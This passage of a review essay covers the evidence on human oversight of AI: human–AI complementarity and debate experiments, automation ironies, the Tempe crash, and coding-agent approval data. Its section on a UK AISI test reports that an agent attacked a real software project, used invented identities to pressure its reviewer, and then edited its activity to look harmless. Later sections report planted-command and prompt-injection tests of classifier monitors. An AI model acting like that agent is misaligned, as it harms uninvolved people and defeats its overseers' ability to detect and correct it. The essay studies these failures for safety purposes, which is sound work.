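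Another possibility is that most experiments gave people no chance to learn. The typical study in the 2024 meta-analysis had one session of about thirty cases, without practice, and never told participants whether they had been right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis first posted in December 2025, compared studies that gave such feedback with studies that didn't. When the AI explained its answers but people got no feedback, human–AI combinations did worse than the better partner alone by 0.31. With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30.

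The reversal is striking, but the positive figure comes from only 24 results and its interval includes zero. Only 10 of the 74 papers included any feedback, and none of the experimenters varied it to test its effect. The studies with feedback may have differed in other ways, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that vary feedback directly. Feedback also requires known answers, which are missing for many of the tasks where oversight matters most.

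### Supervising an AI that is usually right

An AI under real supervision would probably argue for its own best answer and usually be right, unlike the consultants in most debate experiments. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied that situation in *Confirmation bias* and told people that the AI was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".

In the first study, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked and then answered again. GPT-3.5 had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly. People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by always accepting GPT-3.5's direct answers.

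People answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases where the AI's direct answer was wrong, a catch rate of 37.5%. Judging from their overall score, they overrode about 18% of its correct answers. Under the break-even rule, people working with a 75% accurate AI do better than the AI alone only if their catch rate is more than three times their override rate, and here it was only about twice as high. The catch rate also overstates how many errors people caught themselves, because in 20 of the 72 cases the AI had reached the right answer during the conversation.

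Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers, much like a one-round debate. They scored 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference that could be chance. But they did significantly better on the questions the AI had got wrong. Recchia and colleagues had not planned that comparison, so the result needs to be replicated. If it is, it would matter more for safety than the average score, for the same reason that a reviewer can be worth having even when she lowers accuracy.

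The second study gave people more time and let them search the web. The researchers recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants read GPT-4's answer and its argument, then spent about twenty minutes researching it online. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to look into. Those with the list scored 73% and those without it 74%, while GPT-4's answers were 75% accurate. Ten other people, who had a search engine but no AI help, scored 73%, and two of them beat all 106 main participants. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but there is no clear sign that combining people with GPT-4 improved accuracy.

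Worse, doing research online made participants more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, and a $15 bonus for each correct answer did not prevent this. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increased confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Someone who expects the AI to be right may verify one of its claims and take this as support for its conclusion. That is plausible, but the same web pages might also mislead laypeople who had not seen the AI's answer. Distinguishing these explanations would require a much larger group without AI help.

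Recchia and colleagues also reexamined a more encouraging 2022 experiment, led by Samuel Bowman, in which people using a chatbot did better than either people alone or the chatbot alone. On the factual questions, people who talked to the model for longer were less likely to be right. Participants may have succeeded by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. This strategy is sensible for a test, but it will stop working once the AI knows everything its supervisor does.

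### Sending people only the hard cases

Researchers at Google DeepMind got a better result by changing which cases people saw. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied fact-checking, using 1,918 sentences that Gemini models had written. The researchers' AI checker searched the web and judged each sentence fifty times. They took its most common verdict as its answer, and the share of attempts that gave that verdict as its confidence.

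The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time, while people were right 71.3% of the time. Sending those sentences to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

The researchers then gave people help with the difficult sentences from an AI assistant that was worse at judging them than the people were. They compared nine kinds of help with no help, with about 72 people in each group. Showing the AI's reasoning and verdict made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, with no clear overall gain. Showing a case for each side, in a rough version of debate, avoided over-reliance but didn't improve accuracy either. This version had twice as much text as any other, and the raters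 may have ignored it.

Only one version clearly helped. It showed the AI's search results and the passages it had selected, without its reasoning or verdict, and raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. These raters were right about 64.0% of the sentences that the AI got wrong, and disagreed with it on 20.7% of those it got right. The first rate is about three times the second. Because the AI was only 60.5% accurate on these sentences, any ratio above 1.5 would make the raters more accurate than the AI alone. Across the whole set of sentences, the ratio would have to exceed seven. This version therefore worked partly because people were given the sentences where it was easiest to improve on the AI.

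In a further round with more raters per sentence, majority votes with this kind of help brought overall accuracy to 91.3%. But some of the raters had taken part before, and practice probably explains some of the gain. When Jain and colleagues later tested practised raters without help, the same arrangement reached 90.3%. By then the search results no longer made a detectable difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. The researchers also chose the 62% cut-off using the same sentences they tested it on, which may make the result look slightly better than it is.

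Still, this is good evidence that people can add something even when the AI is better overall. The method depends on the AI being uncertain when it is likely to be wrong, because no human sees the sentences it is very confident about.

### Remove the person or redesign the work

One could read the negative average as a reason to remove the person from the decision. Bansal and colleagues pointed out that earlier studies of explanations implied this, if accuracy was all that mattered. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a 2026 review, reaches a similar but more qualified conclusion, that people have repeatedly made decisions worse when the AI was already stronger and the answers could be checked, unless someone deliberately designed the collaboration. If an AI is right 99% of the time on a routine task, a reviewer who overturns one answer in twenty is hard to justify, because most of the overturned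 answers would have been correct.

The other reading is that experimenters have mostly tested a bad design. In over 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. Only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance. These showed a gain of 0.22 over the better partner working alone, which could easily be chance. The 2026 analysis also found better results where people and AI divided the work, but its comparisons were exploratory, and those experiments may have differed from the others in other ways. In MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024), Vaccaro said it can be best to leave "some tasks solely for humans, and some tasks solely for AI".

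These readings are closer than they sound, because the DeepMind arrangement took people out of about 85% of the decisions and gave them better help with the rest. The readings also don't belong to separate professions. AI safety researchers at DeepMind found a useful role for people, while some of the most discouraging evidence about human reviewers comes from researchers who study collaboration.

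Better experiments could settle part of the disagreement. They would randomly assign people to different ways of dividing the same work with an AI, include the AI alone as a comparison, and vary whether people receive feedback. They would also run long enough to show how results change as people gain practice or get bored. If no division of the work beat the AI alone, the case for removing people from that task would be strong.

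If the reviewer is wrong about the same cases as the AI, no redesign will help much. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) works out how the errors of people and AI must be related for the two together to outperform either alone. Current models did not meet these conditions on a range of forecasting tasks, and prompting them to make different errors from people had little effect. This favours removing the person from forecasting, but it is weaker evidence for doing so on tasks where people have knowledge that the AI lacks.

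Accuracy on questions with known answers also can't show whether people should supervise AI systems that might deceive them. Jain and colleagues argue for keeping people involved even if AI raters become better, because a scheming system could sabotage the ratings. They add that people will have to confirm whether an AI is acting on human values, because those values change. The AI systems in their experiments and Recchia's made ordinary mistakes and were not trying to get errors past the reviewer. If an AI were trying to do that, the catch rate in the break-even rule could be far lower than these experiments suggest, but so could the AI's accuracy without a reviewer.

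## Accident investigations and the study of older automated systems

Most experiments on AI advice last a single session, which is too short to show what happens to people who supervise a reliable machine for years. Operators of power stations, chemical plants and airliners have supervised such machines for decades. Human factors researchers have studied these operators in laboratories and after accidents, and some of these researchers expect AI developers to repeat mistakes that other industries have already made.

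### Bainbridge's ironies

The best-known account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), which described industrial plants where a computer normally controlled the process and a human operator stepped in when something went wrong. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued that designers who automate a plant because they think people are unreliable can end up depending on people for the hardest work. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough to specify, which leaves the operator with the tasks nobody could work out how to automate. The operator also has to watch the computer and take over if it fails.

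Taking control requires skill, which fades without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects too far, so the process swings back and forth. After a few years of watching a computer make the adjustments, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner. She will also take over only when something has gone wrong, so she will need more skill than on an ordinary day.

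An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automated system has little time to work out what is happening. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but she can't prepare that way. Her general knowledge of the plant also fades when she doesn't use it. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on skills that their operators had learned under manual control and that the next generation would never acquire. The same could happen in software, since programmers who check AI-written code today probably learned by writing their own.

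People are bad at watching the computer. Bainbridge cited research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm can monitor the system instead, but then someone has to notice if the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a written log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

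Bainbridge's remedies all had drawbacks. Operators could run the plant by hand for part of each shift or practise on a simulator, although no simulator can include a fault that nobody has thought of. The computer could make its decisions slowly and simply enough for a person to follow, even if better methods exist. Bainbridge advised against staging failures to keep operators alert, because operators would stop trusting the system. She thought operators of the most successful automated plants might need the most training, since they would get the least practice on the job.

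In 1997 the human factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation, which is relying on a machine so much that its errors go unnoticed, from disuse, which is ignoring or switching off a machine that would have helped. Disuse often happens because the machine has raised too many false alarms. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch it to manual. Fixing misuse can easily cause disuse. For example, a more sensitive alarm catches more faults but goes off more often when nothing is wrong, so people learn to ignore it.

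### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. An operator sat in the driver's seat, responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the collision from the car's data and a camera pointed at the operator. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

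| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and labels her a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "unknown object" and "vehicle" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Labels her a bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Labels her an unknown object and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
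| 1.2 | Labels her a bicycle, predicts a collision and holds off braking for one second | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The software predicted an object's path from its past positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's label. It kept relabelling the pedestrian, so it kept treating her as a new object. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. When it finally predicted a collision, it waited a second before acting, because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. That second was also meant to give the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. By the time it ended, the software could no longer prevent the crash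 within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She was looking down for about a third of the time that the car was moving on public roads. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react in time.

Uber had made this combination more dangerous. About five months earlier it had stopped putting a second person in each car, which let it test more cars. It also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to under 10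 mph in the other three. Uber's supervisors could watch recordings of operators at work but rarely did, and the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had watched recordings of this operator.

Someone who concentrates on the technology will say that the software misinterpreted what it had detected and that the remedy is better software. Uber wrote a new version that keeps an object's history when its label changes, allows for people crossing anywhere and brakes immediately in an emergency. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version recognised the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and avoided her. The result is clear, but it is much weaker evidence about the software's future errors, because the engineers had already studied this crash in detail.

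The NTSB assumed that experimental software would fail. The danger then depends on what else can prevent an accident, and Uber had removed two safeguards and neglected a third. After the crash, Uber put two people in each car again, installed cameras that sound a chime when the driver looks away, and set up a safety department independent of the developers. Five of the NTSB's six recommendations were about how regulators should examine companies' plans for safe testing, and none concerned the driving software. The sixth was that Uber finish building a safety management system, which the company expected to take four to five years.

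These organisational remedies should help with many kinds of failure, but they are much harder to test. Engineers can run new software through a simulation of the same crash, but they can't repeat that night with a better safety culture to see whether the operator puts her phone away.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's shortcomings as contributing factors. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide. *Unsafe at any AUC* describes her as a "moral crumple zone", the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term for a person who takes the blame when a larger system fails. That seems a little generous, because she was watching television, whereas vigilance experiments study people who try to pay attention and fail. But punishing her doesn't keep the next operator from getting distracted. Uber had caught 18 operators breaking its phone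 rules between April 2017 and February 2018, so it had good reason to expect more violations.

The NTSB's review of earlier research cites studies of industrial monitoring, which found that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that rarely fail. This also makes human checking of AI look less promising. The more accurate an AI is, the more discerning its reviewers must be to improve on its work. If they also become complacent, they will catch a smaller share of its errors at the point where they need to catch more.

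### Safety as a property of the whole system

The Uber car's software recorded no sensor or system failures during the trip, and it handled the emergency as Uber had designed it to. Accidents like this, in which nothing breaks, are the main concern of system safety, a branch of engineering that Nancy Leveson of MIT helped to develop. System safety covers managers, operators and regulators as well as machines, so it belongs to both approaches in this dispute.

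The central idea of this research is that safety is a property of the whole system. A single part can be reliable, meaning that it does what its specification requires, and still be dangerous in a new setting. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, Boeing defended a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner by telling regulators that it had worked well in a military tanker. The airliner's version had important differences that Boeing did not explain to pilots, and fatal crashes followed. A system can also be safe with an unreliable part. Weather forecasts are often wrong, but pilots can fly safely because they get updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

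The forecasting example comes from *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), in which Roel Dobbe, a researcher at Delft University of Technology, responds to the International AI Safety Report. The report defines the safety of an AI system mainly as the avoidance of harmful outputs. Dobbe argues that this confuses safety with reliability, and that no AI model can be safe in isolation. A model that calculates drug doses and gets one in a thousand wrong may be safe enough if a pharmacist independently works out every dose, but lethal if it controls a pump directly. A certificate for the model alone would not show which of these cases applied.

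System safety engineers begin with a particular use, decide what must not happen there and work out what each part must do to prevent it. The developer of a general-purpose model can't begin this way because they don't know most of its eventual uses. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, and that many safety-critical jobs need simpler and more specialised systems. He also criticises the division of technical and non-technical measures between separate working groups in the drafting of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In his view, engineers and social scientists both tend to study their own half of a system and neglect how the halves interact.

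Dobbe makes a convincing argument against certifying a model as safe, but a weaker one for moving effort away from models. Testing a model on its own can still show that it is unsafe for almost any use, for instance because it lies to users whenever this helps it finish a task. Improving a widely used model also benefits thousands of organisations that will never hire a safety engineer.

*Unsafe at any AUC* applies system safety to the organisations that build AI. One of its examples is Silicon Valley Bank, where an internal test showed that rising interest rates would threaten its bonds. The bank's risk staff then changed the assumptions in their model, and about two and a half years later the bank collapsed. AI companies could treat bad safety results the same way.

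The paper acknowledges the limits of its own remedies. It warns that managers cannot install a safety culture the way they install software, and it cites experiments in which appointing a devil's advocate had little effect when colleagues knew the dissent was a formality. A company's official critics may therefore achieve little unless they can delay a product. Debate between AI systems also relies on appointed opponents, though the experiments with human judges suggest such opponents can still be useful.

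### An AI agent in a badly controlled test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was testing how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that in ten of 122 test runs, which used seven models, an agent acted against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented online identities to pressure the person who had to approve it. A human reviewer rejected the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

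The way UK AISI set up the test explains much of what happened. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond the task. No system monitored the agents as they worked. The institute's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. UK AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models became more capable. This looks like a mild case of what sociologist Diane Vaughan, in her study of the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster, called the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept a risky condition because nothing bad has happened yet.

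The model's behaviour also needs explaining, and researchers could investigate it by putting the model back in the same situation many times, which was impossible in Tempe. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic restarted the model from one point in the original run. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

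UK AISI ran its own simulated replays. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that Mythos 5 often justified attacking by concluding, for bad reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. According to The Indian Express's *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, telling the model that its target was a real person unconnected with the test did not make it attack less often. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but weaker problems in other companies' models.

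The replays are good evidence that the model contributed to the incident, because other models in the same situation mostly did not attack. They don't show how often a fresh run would reach that situation. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of the original test's 43 runs, or about 21%, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Replays are also hard to interpret because their targets really are simulated, so the model's conclusion that they were simulated was correct even when its reasoning was not. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting such behaviour as important evidence of a failure.

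The behaviour could affect other people because of the settings. On a closed network, the same model could have tried the same attack without affecting anyone. In its October follow-up, UK AISI (2026) insisted that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves, and treated alignment as a separate problem that also needed work. This seems right, because the best remedy depends on where people use the agent. A testing institute can usually restrict internet access, but a company that wants an agent to buy supplies or fix software online has to allow much more access and therefore rely more on the model's behaviour.

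The reviewer who rejected the malicious code was checking contributions as an ordinary part of running a software project, not to supervise the AI. Such reviewers get regular practice, which Bainbridge's plant operators lacked. Even so, UK AISI wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

### How much of this applies to AI

Engineers have reasonable doubts about this evidence. Accident investigators study few cases, chosen because something went wrong. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. Other companies may have supervised their operators just as badly without hitting anyone, and no accident report would mention them. One investigation therefore can't show how much a second operator reduces the risk.

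Safety researchers can reply that experiments are also poor at finding rare disasters. If a failure happens once in 50,000 trips, an experiment with 1,000 trips has about a 2% chance of including it. One well-documented accident can disprove an assumption, such as Uber's assumption that the operator would take over when the software could not handle a situation. Researchers need experiments or routine records to learn how often operators fail to take over.

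Hindsight is a more serious problem. Once investigators know what happened, the warnings that mattered stand out from the rest. *Unsafe at any AUC* argues that before the great industrial disasters people knew about the risks and did not act. But an organisation that acted on every warning would never launch anything, and accident reports seldom mention the warnings that came to nothing. It is also easy to conclude that a company had an "inadequate safety culture" when it has just killed someone. Investigators can reduce this bias by using evidence of what people knew beforehand. Uber, for example, had trained its operators to watch for jaywalkers while testing software that made no allowance for them. Bainbridge's work is a better reply to the charge of hindsight, because she described the weakness in Uber's arrangement 35 years before the crash.

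Engineers can also object that older machines did not outthink their operators or argue with them, but Bainbridge did consider machines that make better decisions than people. She pointed out that a company installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. The computer is faster and takes more into account, so the operator can't check each decision as it happens. The operator can only judge whether the decisions seem acceptable, and if human judgement was too poor to make them, it may also be too poor to evaluate them. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task" decades before anyone used the term "scalable oversight" for essentially the same problem.

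Her paper is much less useful for understanding deception. Bainbridge knew that an automatic controller could accidentally hide a fault by compensating for it until it was too late. The agent in UK AISI's test, by contrast, edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged its code. *Unsafe at any AUC* rejects the idea that AI is too new for older safety methods and treats surprising behaviour as a normal result of complex systems that people do not understand well. That explanation fits the poorly controlled test better than it fits the agent's attempt to hide what it had done.

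System safety's answer to deceptive machines is to use controls that work whatever the machine is trying to do, such as a closed network. This approach helps less when the main control is a person reading what the machine has written. An opposing debater can warn that person of problems, but someone still has to notice if the warnings stop being informative, as happened when Google DeepMind's trained critic came to object to nearly every solution.

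## Records of people supervising AI in everyday use

Companies that sell coding agents hold better evidence than accident reports of how often supervisors fail when no accident follows. A coding agent is an AI system that writes and runs software on someone's computer and usually asks permission before a risky step. The user sees a command, such as one that installs a package or deletes a folder, and clicks to allow or refuse it. Some programmers do this hundreds of times a day.

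Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked by default before running a command or changing a file. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative in which AI models decide which actions to allow. The company justified it partly on the grounds that users accepted 93% of the prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August users accepted 97%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), and the company made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans.

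### What a 97% approval rate means

Anthropic thinks an approval rate this high suggests that many users click through without reading. That may be true, but the rate alone is poor evidence for it. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of prompts. Someone who refuses 3% of prompts at random would approve 97% and stop only 3% of the dangerous commands. To tell a careful reviewer from a careless one, we need to know which commands were dangerous.

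Most real commands are harmless too. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) estimated that only 0.8% of agents' actions through the company's programming interface were irreversible, so a person who refused exactly those would approve 99.2%. The rise from 93% to 97% is also hard to interpret, because users may have grown tired of the prompts or the models may have proposed fewer bad commands. Anthropic does not describe the sample behind either figure.

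Users' settings are clearer evidence that people dislike supervising AI. By June 2026, about half of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands in advance, and many of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval prompts switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of how agents damage or expose people's files, found that user review was a factor in 105 of the 290 problem reports it examined. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking.

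### The planted-command test

Anthropic also ran an experiment in which it knew the right answer. It hired 1,053 people through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the person approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. Anthropic then had auto mode review the same commands.

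The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, which is enough to fill in the rest:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers refused about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of the ones it blocked. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking study, by contrast, people did better than the AI on the sentences where its confidence was low.

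This is much stronger evidence of inattention than the approval rate, but its strength depends on who the testers were. Anthropic calls them "paid professional testers", while the caption of a chart that the programmer Simon Willison reproduces calls them "paid developers" (Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*). They worked in a test environment, so they had no files of their own to lose. They knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful, but they didn't know what the test was about. A programmer whose own database is at risk probably pays more attention, though this is only a guess. Even if such programmers caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would stop about 41%, less than half the share that auto mode stopped.

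The fall in attention over a session is less certain. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people. Unless the vendor chose at random when each tester saw it, those who had already clicked through 50 prompts may have been hastier from the start. The decline does fit psychologists' long-standing finding that people pay less attention to repeated warnings.

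Anthropic does not report how many harmless commands either side refused in this test, and a system that blocked everything would have scored 100%. In Anthropic's earlier evaluation, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions, but it also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. That is about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses the engineers examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. The engineers wrote that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

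The company's evidence from real use is weaker. The company had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users had chosen their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have had different habits or safer projects.

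### Automate the check or change the question

Engineers conclude that a machine should do the checking. Anthropic's design also deals with judge exploitation more directly than most. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. Debate takes nearly the opposite approach, since its judge depends on what the debaters say. Hiding the explanations makes sense when a command is obviously dangerous, but it would be less useful for judging a research paper.

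Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion. An agent that doesn't stop to ask can work for hours, which presumably brings in more revenue, and the company advertises that customers who adopted auto mode submit about 25% more code changes. This is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment, but it doesn't show that the numbers are wrong, and Anthropic did publish the 17% miss rate. It also paid for outside tests. In one, Trajectory Labs hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against the Claude models running in auto mode.

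Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals, but he points out that it still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent confirmation. He doubts that any classifier could stop an agent from installing a malicious package that looks like an ordinary part of the job. He prefers to run agents where they can't access anything they could damage, much as a system safety engineer might recommend.

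A human factors researcher might conclude instead that Anthropic asked people the wrong question. Users reject only 3% of individual prompts but 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. A plan is easier to understand than a command. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which gives people less information than a plan or a preview of changes. A user who approves even a short command such as "python3 setup.py" is approving whatever the script contains, which the prompt doesn't show.

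But the 39% figure has the same weakness as the 97% one. It shows that people engage with plans, but it doesn't measure whether they catch dangers in them. A user may reject a plan because she prefers a different programming library and still overlook a dangerous step in the next version. To measure that, someone would have to plant dangerous steps in plans, as Anthropic's vendor did with commands.

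In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested some other ways of asking users for permission. 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. Every prompt described the action in plain language.

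People who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones, far above 13.6%, and the plain language may have helped. But the session also took only a few minutes, and more than a third of the actions needed blocking, so nobody had time to get used to approving everything. Some participants may also have welcomed actions that Yan counted as overreach. For example, nearly everyone approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight.

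Another group wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, though writing rules seems like a sensible way to save people's attention. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that decided on everything. It isn't clear why, and the comparison is imperfect because Yan assigned some late recruits only to the rule-writing group.

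In a third group, an AI model approved the actions it classified as safe and referred the rest to the participant. It referred all seven unrequested actions, but participants approved them 46% of the time. Catching such actions therefore doesn't help much if people then approve them. When auto mode blocks an action, it usually prompts the agent to find another approach. It returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

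People also miss defects when they review finished work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with a coding agent, whose code sometimes contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't detect. The participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed only 28 of 71 such defects. When they missed one and rated their confidence, they rated it four or five out of five 79% of the time. They readily noticed defects that made the checks fail.

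A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came in the next task, but only 1 of 11 when one correct piece of work came in between. These numbers are small, and most of the participants were intermediate programmers, so experienced developers might do better. Still, the result suggests that moving people from approving commands to reviewing whole pieces of work won't be enough unless something directs their attention to the likely faults.

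### How people oversee AI at work

Programmers report reviewing AI agents' permission requests with varying care. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default (respondents could choose more than one answer). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that constant approvals defeat the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

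About three quarters of the respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, to delete or to gain extra privileges. If most programmers really do this, Anthropic's testers should have caught more dangerous commands than they did. The two groups may differ, but people also seem to misjudge how careful they are, as the confident participants in Dissanayake's experiment did.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started, by setting limits and planning the work with it. They also watched it run and reviewed the results. They aimed for efficient rather than perfect oversight, and one of their shortcuts was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This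 shortcut misses hidden defects of the kind Dissanayake describes.

Anthropic's usage data shows a similar move away from approving each step. New users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions to monitoring them. That is plausible, though an agent that doesn't stop to ask also gives people more opportunity to interrupt. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, and next most often because Claude was slow or doing too much. These records show that people steer their agents, but not whether they would stop a dangerous action in time.

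All of these people oversaw the agent as part of getting their own work done. Oversight may feel very different to someone whose task is to check an AI that serves other people. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month study of eight university tutors who reviewed an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. Each week the tutors read anonymous transcripts and wrote comments on how the assistant should have behaved.

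The tutors found the workload manageable but the task repetitive, calling it "boring" and "like a chore". They were bothered most by not knowing whether their comments had any effect. The comments mostly had none, because the organisers used them only once, to revise the assistant's instructions in the ninth week. The tutors also disagreed about how much help the assistant should give, and one noticed having judged a behaviour to be a problem in one chat and its opposite to be a problem in another.

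Partway through, the researchers added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to review and a feature that let them share interesting ones with each other. Tutors liked both but remained unsure whether their work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that better software can't make up for an organisation that doesn't act on its overseers' comments or decide what the AI should be doing. The study had eight tutors and didn't count the errors they caught, so it can't show that boredom made them worse at the job. It does show that an attentive overseer may have no influence, a failure that a test of individual judgements would miss.

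An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), suggests that people also need help deciding what to check. Small groups of psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to focus on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses, though for the second approach someone has to tell them what those weaknesses are.

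### Laws that rely on a human overseer

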